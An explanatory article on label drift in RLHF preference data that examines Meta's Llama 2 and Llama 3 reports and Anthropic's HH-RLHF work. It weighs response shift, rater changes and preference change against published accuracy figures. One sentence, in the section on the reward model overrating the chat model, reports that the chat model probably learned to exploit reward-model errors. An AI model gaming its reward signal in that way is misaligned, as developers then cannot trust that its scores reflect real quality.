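# Label drift across rounds of RLHF data collection, and how much of it is preference change

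## What Meta reported from Llama 2 and Llama 3

Llama 2 is a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2023. Meta trained the dialogue version, Llama 2-Chat, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. A reward model learns from these preference pairs to score any response, and the developer then tunes the chat model towards high-scoring responses. Meta went through this cycle repeatedly in the first half of 2023. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives statistics for every weekly batch of pairs and describes how the raters' answers changed. Label drift is any change from one batch to the next in the labels, or in how well a reward model predicts them, whatever the cause.

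### How Meta collected the pairs

Raters wrote their own prompts and, for each one, compared responses from two variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures (the setting that controls how random the wording is). They picked the better response and rated the strength of their preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". They could not declare a tie, so a rater who saw no difference still produced a label, and the indifference shows only in the strength rating.

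Meta collected helpfulness and safety preferences separately, with different guidelines. Safety raters wrote adversarial prompts and also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also judge the safer response better. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, this policy fixed the label, so a change in raters' preferences could not have affected the labels in the data.

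Each new batch enlarged the reward model's training set, and better reward models let Meta train successive chat models, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The newest chat model then supplied responses for later batches. Meta also kept the previous version in the sampling pool for the next round, which gave it a comparison of old and new models on new prompts as a by-product. This is close to an anchor comparison, a fixed kind of comparison that a developer repeats in every batch to check whether raters still judge it the same way, but the prompts and the pair of models changed each time. Meta published no results from these comparisons.

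Meta collected fourteen batches of data but numbered only five model versions, so several batches probably drew on the same version, though Meta did not say which. With that mapping, one could check whether the ratings shifted whenever a new model arrived or changed gradually from week to week, as they might if the raters were changing.

### What changed over fourteen batches

The table shows six of the fourteen batches, with safety and helpfulness pairs combined. An "example" is the dialogue so far plus one response, and a token is a word or part of a word.

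| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547.1 | 159.3 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 3.9 | 652.8 | 182.9 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 3.9 | 662.2 | 210.0 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 674.9 | 214.8 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 811.9 | 251.1 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008.0 | 258.9 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 798.5 | 234.1 |

The weekly count grew about 45-fold, and the last three batches supply 45% of all the pairs. Meta attributed the growth to continually adding raters and to existing raters working faster as they became more familiar with the task.

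The examples also grew 84% longer from the first batch to the last. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to a deliberate choice to collect more multi-turn dialogues, but their figures only partly support that explanation. The average number of turns fell from 4.4 in the first batch to 3.6 in the eighth and ninth, then rose back to 4.3. The average response grew by 63%, which accounts for most of the increase, and extra turns added to it only from about the tenth batch onwards. The raters' task therefore changed from comparing two responses of roughly 160 tokens each to comparing two of roughly 260.

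The most important change for label drift is in the strength ratings. Meta charted the mix of ratings by batch but did not print the percentages. The share of "negligibly better / unsure" rises over time, in Meta's word "dramatically", while the share of "significantly better" falls. Meta's explanation is that the chat models supplying the responses kept improving, and raters find it hard to choose between two responses of equally high quality. This reference calls that response shift, where the responses being judged change but the judging rule stays the same.

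Other results in the same report lend this some support. The models did improve. Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3, and GPT-4, which Meta used as a more neutral judge, still favoured the latest version more than 60% of the time. The low-scoring tail of the reward distribution also shrank with each successive version, which leaves fewer pairs that set a bad answer against a good one. Meta also measured how much its models' responses overlapped, though it did not connect this result with the ratings. It drew 25 responses to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts at a range of temperatures, and found that RLHF removed most of the variety from the factual answers but kept it in the creative ones. Two near-identical answers to a factual question would leave a rater with little choice but "unsure".

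The best support for Meta's explanation comes from its final human evaluations, where three raters judged each comparison independently. Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree completely. On helpfulness, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Agreement was lowest between closely matched models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, and highest when one model clearly won, as in the comparison of the 34-billion version with Falcon's 40-billion model. The judging task was the same and only the gap between the models differed, so agreement rose with the gap. Meta's explanation depends on this effect, but these evaluations don't show how large it was across the fourteen batches.

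### Rival explanations that Meta's account leaves open

Meta's appendix describes several other changes that ran alongside the improvement in the models, and the chart of ratings cannot separate them.

The first is the raters. A batch of 249,356 comparisons needs far more people than a batch of 5,561, and newcomers may use a four-step scale differently from the people who started the project. Meta screened its annotators with several tests, including one with 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, which candidates passed by agreeing with Meta's own team on more than 26. Such a test should narrow the differences between old and new raters, if everyone took it. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what six model-development projects had disclosed about their data, interprets the tests as part of collecting demonstration answers and concludes that it is unknown whether they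 also covered the people who compared responses. Meta wrote that the tests selected annotators for its "different data collection tasks", which leaves it unclear whether those tasks included comparisons.

Raters' growing familiarity with the task could also change labels, even without new recruits. A rater who has seen several thousand pairs has a better sense of how far apart two responses can be, and may come to reserve "significantly better" for extreme cases. The same pair would then get a weaker rating in June than in March. That would be a judgement change, because the rater is applying a different standard, but the rater would not necessarily want anything different from a chat model. The only effect of familiarity that Meta reported was that its raters became faster.

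Meta also asked its raters to start with relatively simple prompts and move progressively to more complex ones, which it called a curriculum. To illustrate this, it sampled responses to the helpfulness prompts in each batch, scored the responses with a reward model, and plotted the highest and median scores per batch. Both decline over time, which Meta interprets as a sign that the later prompts are harder on average.

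This reading needs some care. For a prompt *x* with chosen response *y_c* and rejected response *y_r*, the basic loss that trains the reward model is

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ),

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula. One could add ten points to every response to a particular prompt and the loss would not change, so this training does not by itself make scores comparable between prompts. Meta had a partial answer to this. It collected seven-point quality ratings from three annotators per answer and found that average reward scores rose in step with them, which suggests that the scores carry some absolute meaning. The declining curve is therefore reasonable evidence that the prompts got harder, and the instruction to the raters makes it likely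 in any case.

The effect of harder prompts on the strength ratings is less clear. Two variants may both fail on a difficult request, leaving the rater unsure, or only one may succeed, producing a strong preference. Meta did not report ratings by prompt difficulty. If the first pattern dominated, part of the rise in "unsure" ratings came from Meta's move to harder prompts and would have appeared even if the chat model had never improved.

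The instructions also changed, because Meta revised its safety guidelines during the project to include newly identified risks. A revised guideline can reverse the label on a pair even if nobody's preferences have changed. These revisions probably had a modest effect on the overall chart, because safety pairs were a minority. In one later experiment, Meta had about 0.1 million of them, compared with 0.9 million for helpfulness.

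All of these would produce a chart much like the one Meta published. A change in the raters' preferences might too, and Meta reported no test that would detect one, such as showing raters a pair from an early batch again. Meta never claimed that preferences had changed. It was describing its data collection, and the better-models explanation was sufficient for that purpose.

### The warning about accuracy

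Touvron and colleagues wrote in the Llama 2 paper that reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" if the model is not exposed to the new distribution of responses, and that it was therefore important to gather fresh pairs from the latest chat model before each new round of tuning. This is narrower than the claim that reward models go stale, for which Llama 2 is often cited. For the mechanism, which it called hyper-specialization, the paper cited work from 2020, about three years before Llama 2, so that work cannot be a measurement on Llama 2's data.

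Meta could have measured the decline by scoring one week's reward model on the next week's held-out pairs, since it set aside 1,000 examples from every batch as a test set. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy near 63%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, or about 2.2 points for the difference between two batches. A five-point drop from one batch to the next would have been detectable.

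The Llama 2 report pools the test sets from all batches and gives no accuracy figure for any single batch. Meta's final helpfulness reward model agreed with the human choice on 63.2% of the pooled helpfulness pairs, and its safety reward model agreed on 64.5% of the pooled safety pairs. GPT-4, asked to choose between the two responses without any training on Meta's labels, agreed on 58.6% and 58.1%. Meta also reported its reward models' accuracy by preference strength, again for all batches together, and stronger preferences were easier to predict.

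In the only result that follows the data over time, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing set of weekly data. Accuracy generally rose with more data and larger models, and had not levelled off. This does not contradict Meta's warning about declining accuracy. If the test pool spans all fourteen batches, each added week both enlarges the training set and brings it closer to that week's test pairs, and these two effects cannot be separated from a rising curve alone. The curve would look the same even if a reward model had lost accuracy on each new batch before retraining, so Meta's results do not demonstrate the decline it described. Meta responded by collecting new pairs from the newest model, which is sensible if the decline is real and costs only money if it is not.

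### What RLHF-V3 forgot

The loss Meta reported between rounds was in the chat model. Up to RLHF-V4, Meta tuned Llama 2-Chat only by rejection sampling. In this method, the current model generates several answers to each prompt, and the chat model is trained on the answer the reward model scores highest. Meta later added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly updates the model on its own newly generated outputs.

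Up to RLHF-V3, the winning samples came only from the preceding version, so V3 trained only on samples from V2. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta noticed this by reading outputs and did not measure it.

For later versions, Meta mixed in the best samples from all earlier rounds, including V1 and V2. It reported, without giving specific figures, that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably. The episode resembles label drift because newer data displaced older data, but the labels played no part in it. The model got worse at a skill that the newest samples didn't exercise, and recovered when older samples were added back.

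### Llama 3's six rounds

A year later Meta followed the same general plan on a larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Post-training, meaning everything after the initial training on large amounts of text, ran for six rounds. In each round Meta collected new preference pairs and demonstrations, and sampled synthetic data from the latest models.

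For Llama 3, Meta deployed several models after every round and had raters compare responses from two different ones for each prompt. The models could differ in training data and in strengths, such as coding. The preference-strength scale kept four steps, with "marginally better" now the lowest. Meta made the Llama 2 curriculum an explicit rule, raising the complexity of prompts as the model improved after each round and aiming them at areas where it lagged. Meta also reviewed the incoming data and gave raters "systematic, actionable feedback". This probably improved quality, but it also means that Meta changed the raters' judgements during the project.

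The main novelty in Llama 3 was that raters could edit the better response after choosing it, either by rewriting it or by prompting the model with feedback. Some prompts therefore have three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Meta described editing as a way to get better responses. It also eases the difficulty Llama 2's raters had in choosing between nearly equal responses, because the edit creates a third that should be clearly better. However, the edited response is automatically ranked first, and Meta mentions no independent rater who confirmed the order.

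For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but trained the chat model mainly on the latest batches. It trained the chat model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model without using a reward model, making the chosen response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Meta said it favored recent pairs for DPO because they come from the best models of the previous round and so resemble what the current model would write. The only reason it gave for training the reward model on all the data was that it was following Llama 2.

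Meta's decision to keep the early labels suggests it thought the responses had changed but the raters' standard had not. If Meta had believed that its raters wanted different things in round six than in round one, it would naturally have dropped the early labels, because they would have taught the reward model outdated preferences. This is weak evidence about the raters, though, since a large dataset is worth having even if some of it is stale. Simulations can test more directly whether old pairs help or hurt a reward model.

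Meta applied a stricter version of the rule to its experimental image-understanding models. Raters compared outputs from a pool of the best recent models, which Meta refreshed every week. For DPO, Meta kept only recent batches and dropped any that were "sufficiently off-policy", meaning too far from what the current model produces, for example after a change of the underlying pre-trained model. Here the paper identifies distribution shift between rounds as the problem, but it does not report how large the shift was.

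The way Meta filtered Llama 3's ratings also makes any drift in them harder to see. For both the reward model and DPO, Meta trained only on pairs labeled "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest. For Llama 2, it had kept the weaker pairs and added a margin to the loss, which required the reward model to separate the two scores by more when the rater's preference was stronger. The margin raised average accuracy on helpfulness only from 62.5% to 63.0%, and Meta removed it for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. If the share of weak ratings rose from round to round, as it had for Llama 2, the filter would have discarded a growing fraction of each new batch, and the remaining pairs would all still have had strong ratings.

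The published statistics for Llama 3 cover all rounds together, so nobody outside Meta can check whether labels drifted between rounds. General English made up 82% of the comparisons, and coding, multilingual, and reasoning and tool-use pairs made up 5 to 7% each. The average prompt grew from 31.4 tokens in Llama 2 to 44.5 in Llama 3, and the average response from 234.1 to 284.0, which Meta took to indicate more complex tasks. Meta did not report the total number of pairs, a breakdown of strength ratings or reward-model accuracy by round.

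### What developers have disclosed since

Meta disclosed less about later releases. The model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, mentions a combination of human-generated data from vendors and synthetic data but doesn't describe rounds of data collection. Chalkidis checked the public documentation of each project he examined for answers to ten questions, such as who the raters were, how many pairs there were and whether the developer filtered them. Only the early reports from the GPT, Claude and Llama projects gave high-quality answers. After that, disclosure "substantially declined or stopped".

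Among the other open-weight model families, Google's Gemma reports mention preference pairs collected from human raters but omit the number of pairs, the filtering and the instructions. Alibaba's Qwen reports are a little more specific. For Qwen 2, annotators ranked several responses to each instruction, and the model first trained on that fixed collection. In a second stage, the reward model selected the best and worst of the model's new responses, and those pairs were used for further DPO. In such a loop, the responses come from the current model, but no person judges them. Any change in the labels therefore comes from the responses or the reward model, and the human preferences behind the labels date from the original collection.

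Chalkidis suggests that, besides commercial secrecy, developers may have been silent because they turned to reasoning and other new capabilities, had little new to say about human feedback, and replaced much of it with model-generated feedback. The public record has not grown much since. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference text updated since publication, no open model as of 2026 has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. The same text calls the need for pairs from the current family of models "not well documented" and cites Llama 2 and the early Claude reports as the main examples of the practice.

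*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of chat models in production, supplies the kind of table that Llama 2 lacked. It tests reward models on successive batches, including ones collected after their training data ended. On those later batches, accuracy was about 55 to 60% for what the paper calls static chat data and 50 to 55% for interactive chat data, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on a batch rose consistently once that batch joined the training set. For example, a reward model whose data ended on 18 November 2024 scored 61.9% and 54.6% on two sets that were new to it, and the next model did substantially better on both.

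The paper concludes that each batch captures "relatively distinct preference patterns" and that newer data does little to improve predictions on older batches. If the test pairs stayed out of training, the results show that old reward models were less accurate on new batches, which is the decline Meta had warned about. They also show that reward models could learn the new labels, so these cannot have been mostly random choices between equally good answers, and something systematic differed from batch to batch.

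The phrase "preference patterns" does not establish that raters' preferences changed. Each batch has its own prompts and model versions, and perhaps its own raters and instructions, and a reward model can learn regularities in any of these. An old reward model can also do badly on new data when raters' preferences are unchanged, if the new responses are unlike those it was trained on. Batch-by-batch accuracy can therefore show that drift exists and roughly how large it is, but measuring how much of it comes from the raters requires labels on the same pairs at different times.

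## What Anthropic reported from five weeks of online collection

More than a year before Llama 2, Anthropic ran a similar project and published its reward model's accuracy on each round of data separately, which Meta did not do. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported lower accuracy on each later round and attributed this to better responses, the same explanation Meta later gave for its weaker ratings. One sentence about raters' expectations is the closest the paper comes to suggesting that their preferences had changed.

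### How Anthropic built the three sets

Crowdworkers held open-ended text conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate red-teaming task, workers tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response. Almost all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters.

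Anthropic began with a single language model, trained to behave as if it always had a long prompt in front of it. Anthropic had written this prompt, which contained example dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The training technique is called context distillation. Conversations with this model make up the base set, which has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

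Anthropic then trained a reward model on the base set and used it for rejection sampling. The context-distilled model wrote several responses to each message, usually 16, and workers saw the one that the reward model scored highest. Unlike Meta, Anthropic did not train the chat model on the winning responses. In tests with 1, 4, 16 and 64 responses per message, workers preferred the ones chosen from larger sets. The rejection-sampling set has 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 from red-teaming.

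The online set came from models that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF. Roughly weekly for about five weeks, Anthropic added the new comparisons to the old ones, retrained the reward model and the chat model from scratch, and deployed the new chat model to the workers. It collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming data. It often deployed several versions at once, partly to compare them and partly because RLHF narrows the range of responses a model gives.

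Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, as Meta's raters did. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally. A growing share of "unsure" answers, like the one Meta charted, would therefore appear only in the number of discarded comparisons, which Bai and colleagues did not report by round.

The online set also includes edited responses, which the others lack. During that phase, freelancers hired through Upwork could edit one of the two responses, and Anthropic stored the edited version as the winner over the original. This affected less than 10% of the online data, so it can explain only a small part of any difference between the sets.

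### One reward model, three test sets

Anthropic's final reward model, trained on all three sets, matched the workers' choice on 74% of held-out base comparisons, 70% of rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% of online comparisons.

Anthropic's three figures come from one model that had already trained on data from every round, so they measure how hard each set remains after retraining. To measure how much accuracy a reward model loses on newer data, Anthropic would have had to train one on the base set alone and test it on the later sets. That model would probably have scored below 67% on the online comparisons. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses, and that they lose more on unfamiliar responses.

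Most of the differences are too large to be chance. The public versions of these test sets hold about 2,300 (base), 2,700 (rejection sampling) and 1,100 (online) helpfulness pairs, according to *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024). If Anthropic tested on the same pairs, the standard errors are about 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points. The seven-point gap between base and online is about four standard errors, while the three-point gap between rejection sampling and online is less than two. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because comparisons from one conversation are not independent. Bai and colleagues did not specify whether the base test set included red-teaming comparisons, which the online set lacks, but it probably did not, because the chart beside the figures covers only helpfulness.

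Bai and colleagues took the decline to mean that "distinguishing among higher quality samples is becoming more challenging". They had good reason to think the samples had improved, because the final reward model scored rejection-sampled responses higher than base responses and online responses highest, and workers clearly preferred the online models to models trained without the online data.

A separate analysis in the paper's appendix looks at the same effect from another direction. Anthropic took only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that reward-model accuracy fell as it raised the threshold. The authors cautioned that this result mixes three effects:

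- Telling sophisticated responses apart may be harder and may require a more capable reward model.
- The data contain few very good responses for the reward model to learn from.
- Two responses that both score highly will tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to separate than a random pair.

The scarcity of good examples probably explains little of the drop from 74% to 67%. The rejection-sampling set had more helpfulness comparisons than the base set, yet the reward model was less accurate on it. In Anthropic's fit of accuracy to the amount of helpfulness data, each doubling of the data adds at most about one percentage point. Similar scores between the compared responses are a more likely explanation, and converting the reported accuracies into score gaps shows how much the gaps would have to narrow.

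None of the three effects involves the raters, but the threshold analysis does not hold the raters constant. If its test pairs came from both the base and rejection-sampling rounds, the high-scoring pairs came disproportionately from the later round and were labeled by the raters working for Anthropic at that time.

### Who was judging

Bai and colleagues warned that they had not held the pool of crowdworkers fixed, and that the workers' quality "probably improved as the project went on". They said this made it harder to judge whether online training had worked.

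Early on, Anthropic found that roughly 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had produced about 80% of the data. It read their conversations, kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied, and added others from Upwork, for a select group of about 30. It did not choose workers by how well their labels agreed with anyone else's, and when it later checked about 320 pairs, its own researchers matched the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. Because so few people did most of the work, one prolific worker's arrival or departure could noticeably change the labels in a round.

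Better workers would not by themselves explain the lower accuracy, because more careful raters should give more consistent labels, which a reward model can predict more easily. Better raters may therefore have hidden part of the effect of closer responses. However, Anthropic suspected that experienced workers drifted towards "more esoteric interactions" because it discouraged repetition. Unusual conversations could make the pairs harder to judge, but that would be response shift.

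Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites the project as an example of treating raters' labels as evidence about a question rather than treating raters as an extension of the developer's judgment. This approach left Anthropic without a fixed standard for detecting a slow change in the workers' judgments. The usual safeguard is a set of "golden" comparisons that researchers label carefully and send to every rater. Bai and colleagues wrote that such methods were hard to adapt to open-ended conversation.

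Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, and choosing between responses became harder as the conversations grew more sophisticated. Anthropic added that its frequent model updates made the comparisons "a moving target". The lower agreement on harder material, among people judging the same pair, is modest support for Anthropic's explanation of the accuracy figures.

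### The sentence about expectations

The remark about expectations concerns Elo scores, which come from chess. Workers chatted with two models at once and chose between their responses at each turn, and Anthropic converted the win rates into a single score per model. A model that leads another by Δ points should win a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

of the comparisons. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and equal scores mean 50%.

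Anthropic had run such a comparison in 2021, using models with the example dialogues in their prompts. In 2022 it repeated the comparison with the context-distilled versions, which behave similarly, and found the scores "more compressed", meaning that the gaps between models were smaller. Bai and colleagues thought the main cause was that they had used top-p sampling, which restricts a model to its more probable words, in 2021 but not in 2022. They added that the difference might also come from changes in the pool of workers, or from "changes in crowdworker expectations", because the workers had by then mostly been talking to better, RLHF-trained models.

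The evidence for changed expectations is therefore one difference between two experiments run at different times, with different sampling and partly different workers. Anthropic knew the workers had been exposed to better models and guessed that this might have affected their choices. It did not ask anyone to judge an old comparison again, and it favored a simpler explanation.

Higher expectations also might not compress Elo scores. If a worker who has used better models marks every response down by the same amount *b*, the *b* cancels in any choice between two responses, as a constant added to both reward scores does in Meta's loss, and the worker makes the same choice. For the gaps to shrink, the worker would have to stop caring about differences between two weak responses, or come to value different qualities in them. Either would be a real change in judgment, and the second would be close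 to a change in preference. Indecision about two poor responses might also shrink the gaps, though Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure.

The guess is also about workers judging older, weaker models after seeing better ones. The 67% figure is for pairs of good responses, so even if the guess is right, it does not directly explain the lower accuracy on online data.

### Fresh data against the same amount of old data

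Bai and colleagues tested whether collecting data from ever newer models had been worthwhile. Workers clearly preferred the online model to earlier ones, but Anthropic had trained it on about 20% more data, with better training settings. To remove these advantages, they ran two RLHF trainings with 52-billion-parameter models and identical settings, using only helpfulness data. One used the base set of about 44,000 comparisons, and the other used the same number drawn evenly from the three sets. For each run, they trained a reward model and tuned a chat model against it. Workers compared the two chat models at several points in training and clearly preferred the one trained on the mixed data.

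This is good evidence that comparisons from newer models are more useful than the same number of additional comparisons from the original model. Dataset size and training settings can't explain the gain. However, the mixture also contained rejection-sampling data, which could have produced some or all of it. The two chat models trained on different prompts as well as different labels, because Anthropic took each run's training prompts from that run's own comparisons and supplemented them with model-written prompts.

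The experiment cannot separate the effect of better responses from the effect of different raters. The fresh comparisons contained better responses, which taught the reward model about the kind of answer it would score during training. They also came from a later and probably more skilled group of workers, as Anthropic itself noted. And if the workers' preferences had changed, those who judged the final comparison would have favored a model trained on recent labels for that reason alone. Any of the three could explain Anthropic's result. To distinguish between them, Anthropic could have had its late-stage workers relabel the base comparisons, trained a third model on the new labels, and compared it with the model trained on the original ones. A gain from relabeling alone would have pointed to the raters.

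### Where the reward model overrated the chat model

As RLHF training went on, Anthropic's reward model predicted much larger Elo gains than the workers' choices showed. Bai and colleagues call this a robustness failure and try to break it into parts in Appendix B.4. They attribute "a significant proportion" of the discrepancy to distribution shift but do not give a percentage.

The gap between the reward model's predictions and the workers' verdict came largely from testing the reward model on a different kind of conversation, not from a shift between early and late rounds. In the routine checks during training, the chat model wrote only the final response in a conversation, and other models had written all the earlier turns. In the tests with workers, the two competing models wrote every turn. When Anthropic applied the reward model to the workers' conversations, its predictions came much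 closer to their verdict.

Anthropic also checked whether the remaining error came from the size of the scores. It recomputed the Elo ratings using only which response in each pair the reward model scored higher, and this made little difference. The remaining error was therefore disagreement between the reward model and the workers about which response was better. Some of this disagreement is probably error that the chat model had learned to exploit, since training rewards whatever the reward model scores highly. The reward model had also learned from labels collected over the whole project, while the workers in these tests were judging near its end. Any change in workers' judgment over that time would add to the disagreement, and nothing in the appendix can detect such a change.

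### Re-analyses of the public data

Anthropic released the comparisons as the HH-RLHF dataset, which keeps the three helpfulness rounds separate. Other researchers have used it heavily, but few have looked at it round by round. Liu and colleagues did so while cleaning it. For each pair, they asked GPT-4 four times to pick the better response. They then counted the pairs in which it picked the workers' choice at least three times and those in which it picked the other response at least three times. The table compares the agreement rates calculated from their counts with Anthropic's own figures. The last column gives the share of pairs on which GPT-4 split two against two.

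| Helpfulness test set | Anthropic's final reward model | GPT-4 agrees with the workers | GPT-4 splits 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74% | 76% | 3.1% |
| Rejection sampling | 70% | 68% | 3.8% |
| Online | 67% | 55% | 5.3% |

GPT-4 judged every set with the same prompt, so its standard did not change between rounds, but its agreement with the workers fell by 21 points. The prompt always listed the workers' choice first. If GPT-4 tended to favor the first response, that would have raised its agreement on all three sets, and the real figure for online pairs could be even closer to the 50% expected from guessing. The prompt also told GPT-4 to weigh harmlessness as heavily as helpfulness, which was not quite the workers' task.

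This cannot be only because the online pairs were too close to call. If GPT-4 had been choosing at random, four independent answers would have split two to two on about 37% of pairs, but they did so on 5%. (This is suggestive at best, because at a low temperature GPT-4 would repeat its answer even on close pairs.) The workers' labels were not random either, since Anthropic's reward model could predict 67% of them. So on online pairs, the workers appear to have followed a preference that a reward model could learn from their labels but that GPT-4 did not share.

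The workers' preferences may have differed from GPT-4's all along, rather than changed. When one response is plainly better, as it often was in the base set, almost any judge will choose it. When both responses are good, the choice depends on smaller matters like tone, length or level of detail, so existing differences in taste begin to decide the label. The online responses also came from models that Anthropic had tuned to please these same workers, so in many pairs both responses would already have had the qualities the workers most obviously liked.

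Liu and colleagues also tested ten ready-made reward models on cleaned versions of the sets. Seven were least accurate on the online pairs, scoring 4 to 15 points lower than on the base pairs. The other three scored below 50% on the base pairs, so they were not measuring helpfulness as the workers judged it. Accuracy therefore falls for models other than Anthropic's reward model and GPT-4, though the cleaning makes the exact figures hard to compare with Anthropic's.

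*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) pooled the rounds and searched HH-RLHF for wrong labels by looking for similar pairs that contradicted each other, then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the suspect labels. Gemini classified about 15% of randomly chosen training pairs as mislabeled. These classifications are uncertain, since three models from different developers all agreed on only 48% of the test pairs they reviewed. Correcting the flagged training labels raised accuracy on the full test set only from 68.5% to 69.0%.

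Qwen3.5-9B, the model Song and colleagues used, is four years newer than Anthropic's reward model, but it was only about as accurate on the pooled test set as Anthropic's was on its three helpfulness sets. If Anthropic's model had struggled mainly because it was not capable enough to tell sophisticated responses apart, one would expect a modern model to do noticeably better. The similar accuracy suggests that the pairs and their labels limit accuracy more than the model's capability does. The comparison is imperfect, because Song and colleagues included harmlessness pairs in their test set and a 9-billion-parameter model is small for 2026.

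*RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF and found that it still disagreed with 25% of them. The paper treated those labels as mistakes, and flipping them improved the chat models it trained. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trained 54 reward models on the dataset, but divided it into helpful and harmless comparisons, not by round. Wrong or unpredictable labels could account for part of the online set's lower accuracy if they were more common there, but neither of these papers reports them by round, and Song's analysis doesn't either.

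None of these re-analyses trained a reward model on one round and tested it on another, although the public splits make this straightforward. Training on the base set and testing on the online set would show how well a reward model predicts later labels, which Anthropic's paper does not report. It would be more informative to have one group of people relabel a few hundred pairs from each round in random order. If their agreement with one another fell from base to online about as much as Anthropic's accuracy did, smaller quality differences between responses would be enough to explain the decline. If they agreed with one another as often on online pairs as on base pairs but matched the original labels less, the workers of 2022 would be the more likely cause of the decline.

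## How much of the decline arithmetic can explain

A reward model's accuracy on a batch is an average over easy and hard pairs. If the share of hard pairs grows, the average falls, even if every rater would judge every pair as before. Meta and Anthropic published enough figures to estimate the size of this effect, which could account for a decline as large as Anthropic's.

### A changing mix of ratings

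Touvron and colleagues reported the accuracy of their final helpfulness reward model separately for each strength rating. The table combines those accuracies with two invented mixes of ratings. The change from one mix to the other is in the same direction as the change in Meta's chart, but the proportions are not taken from the chart.

| Strength rating | Reward-model accuracy (Meta) | Early mix (invented) | Late mix (invented) |
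|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 35% | 25% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 35% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 10% | 30% |
| Average accuracy | | 68.5% | 62.7% |

Accuracy falls by almost six points, although the reward model is exactly as accurate on each kind of pair as before. Most of the fall comes from the 20% of pairs that move from the strongest rating to the weakest. The reward model is 26 points less accurate on pairs with the weakest rating than on those with the strongest, so this shift alone lowers accuracy by 0.20 × 26 = 5.2 points.

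The invented early and late mixes may be too far apart, since Meta's average over all its helpfulness test pairs was 63.2%, close to the late figure. If the fourteen batches contributed equally to that test set, either the strong early mix did not last long or the final batches had even weaker ratings than the invented late mix.

Meta's own figures include a real case of the same effect. Its safety reward model, tested on safety pairs, was more accurate at every strength rating than its helpfulness reward model was on helpfulness pairs, from 94.3% against 80.7% on "significantly better" to 55.3% against 54.7% on "unsure". Yet the safety model averaged only 64.5%, barely above the helpfulness model's 63.2%. Any mix of ratings that gives the helpfulness model its 63.2% average would give the safety model at least 68%. The minimum comes from a mix of only the strongest and weakest ratings. The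 safety pairs must therefore have had weaker ratings, which lowered the safety model's average by more than three points. This is plausible, since in 82% of safety pairs the two responses were either both safe or both unsafe.

### A narrowing gap between responses

Anthropic did not report accuracy by strength rating, but its three accuracy figures allow a different calculation. The Bradley-Terry model is a standard formula for turning scores into choices. It gives the probability that a rater picks the higher-scoring of two responses as

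p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the gap between their scores. This is the Elo formula in different units, with one unit of Δ equal to about 174 Elo points. Solving for the gap gives Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Anthropic's accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67% on the base, rejection-sampling and online sets correspond to gaps of 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71. If the typical gap were about one third smaller in the online set than in the base set, accuracy would fall by the full amount without any change in how the workers judged.

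The formula fits Anthropic's data reasonably well. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the score gap and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness pairs followed the curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming pairs were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right a little more often than the formula predicted.

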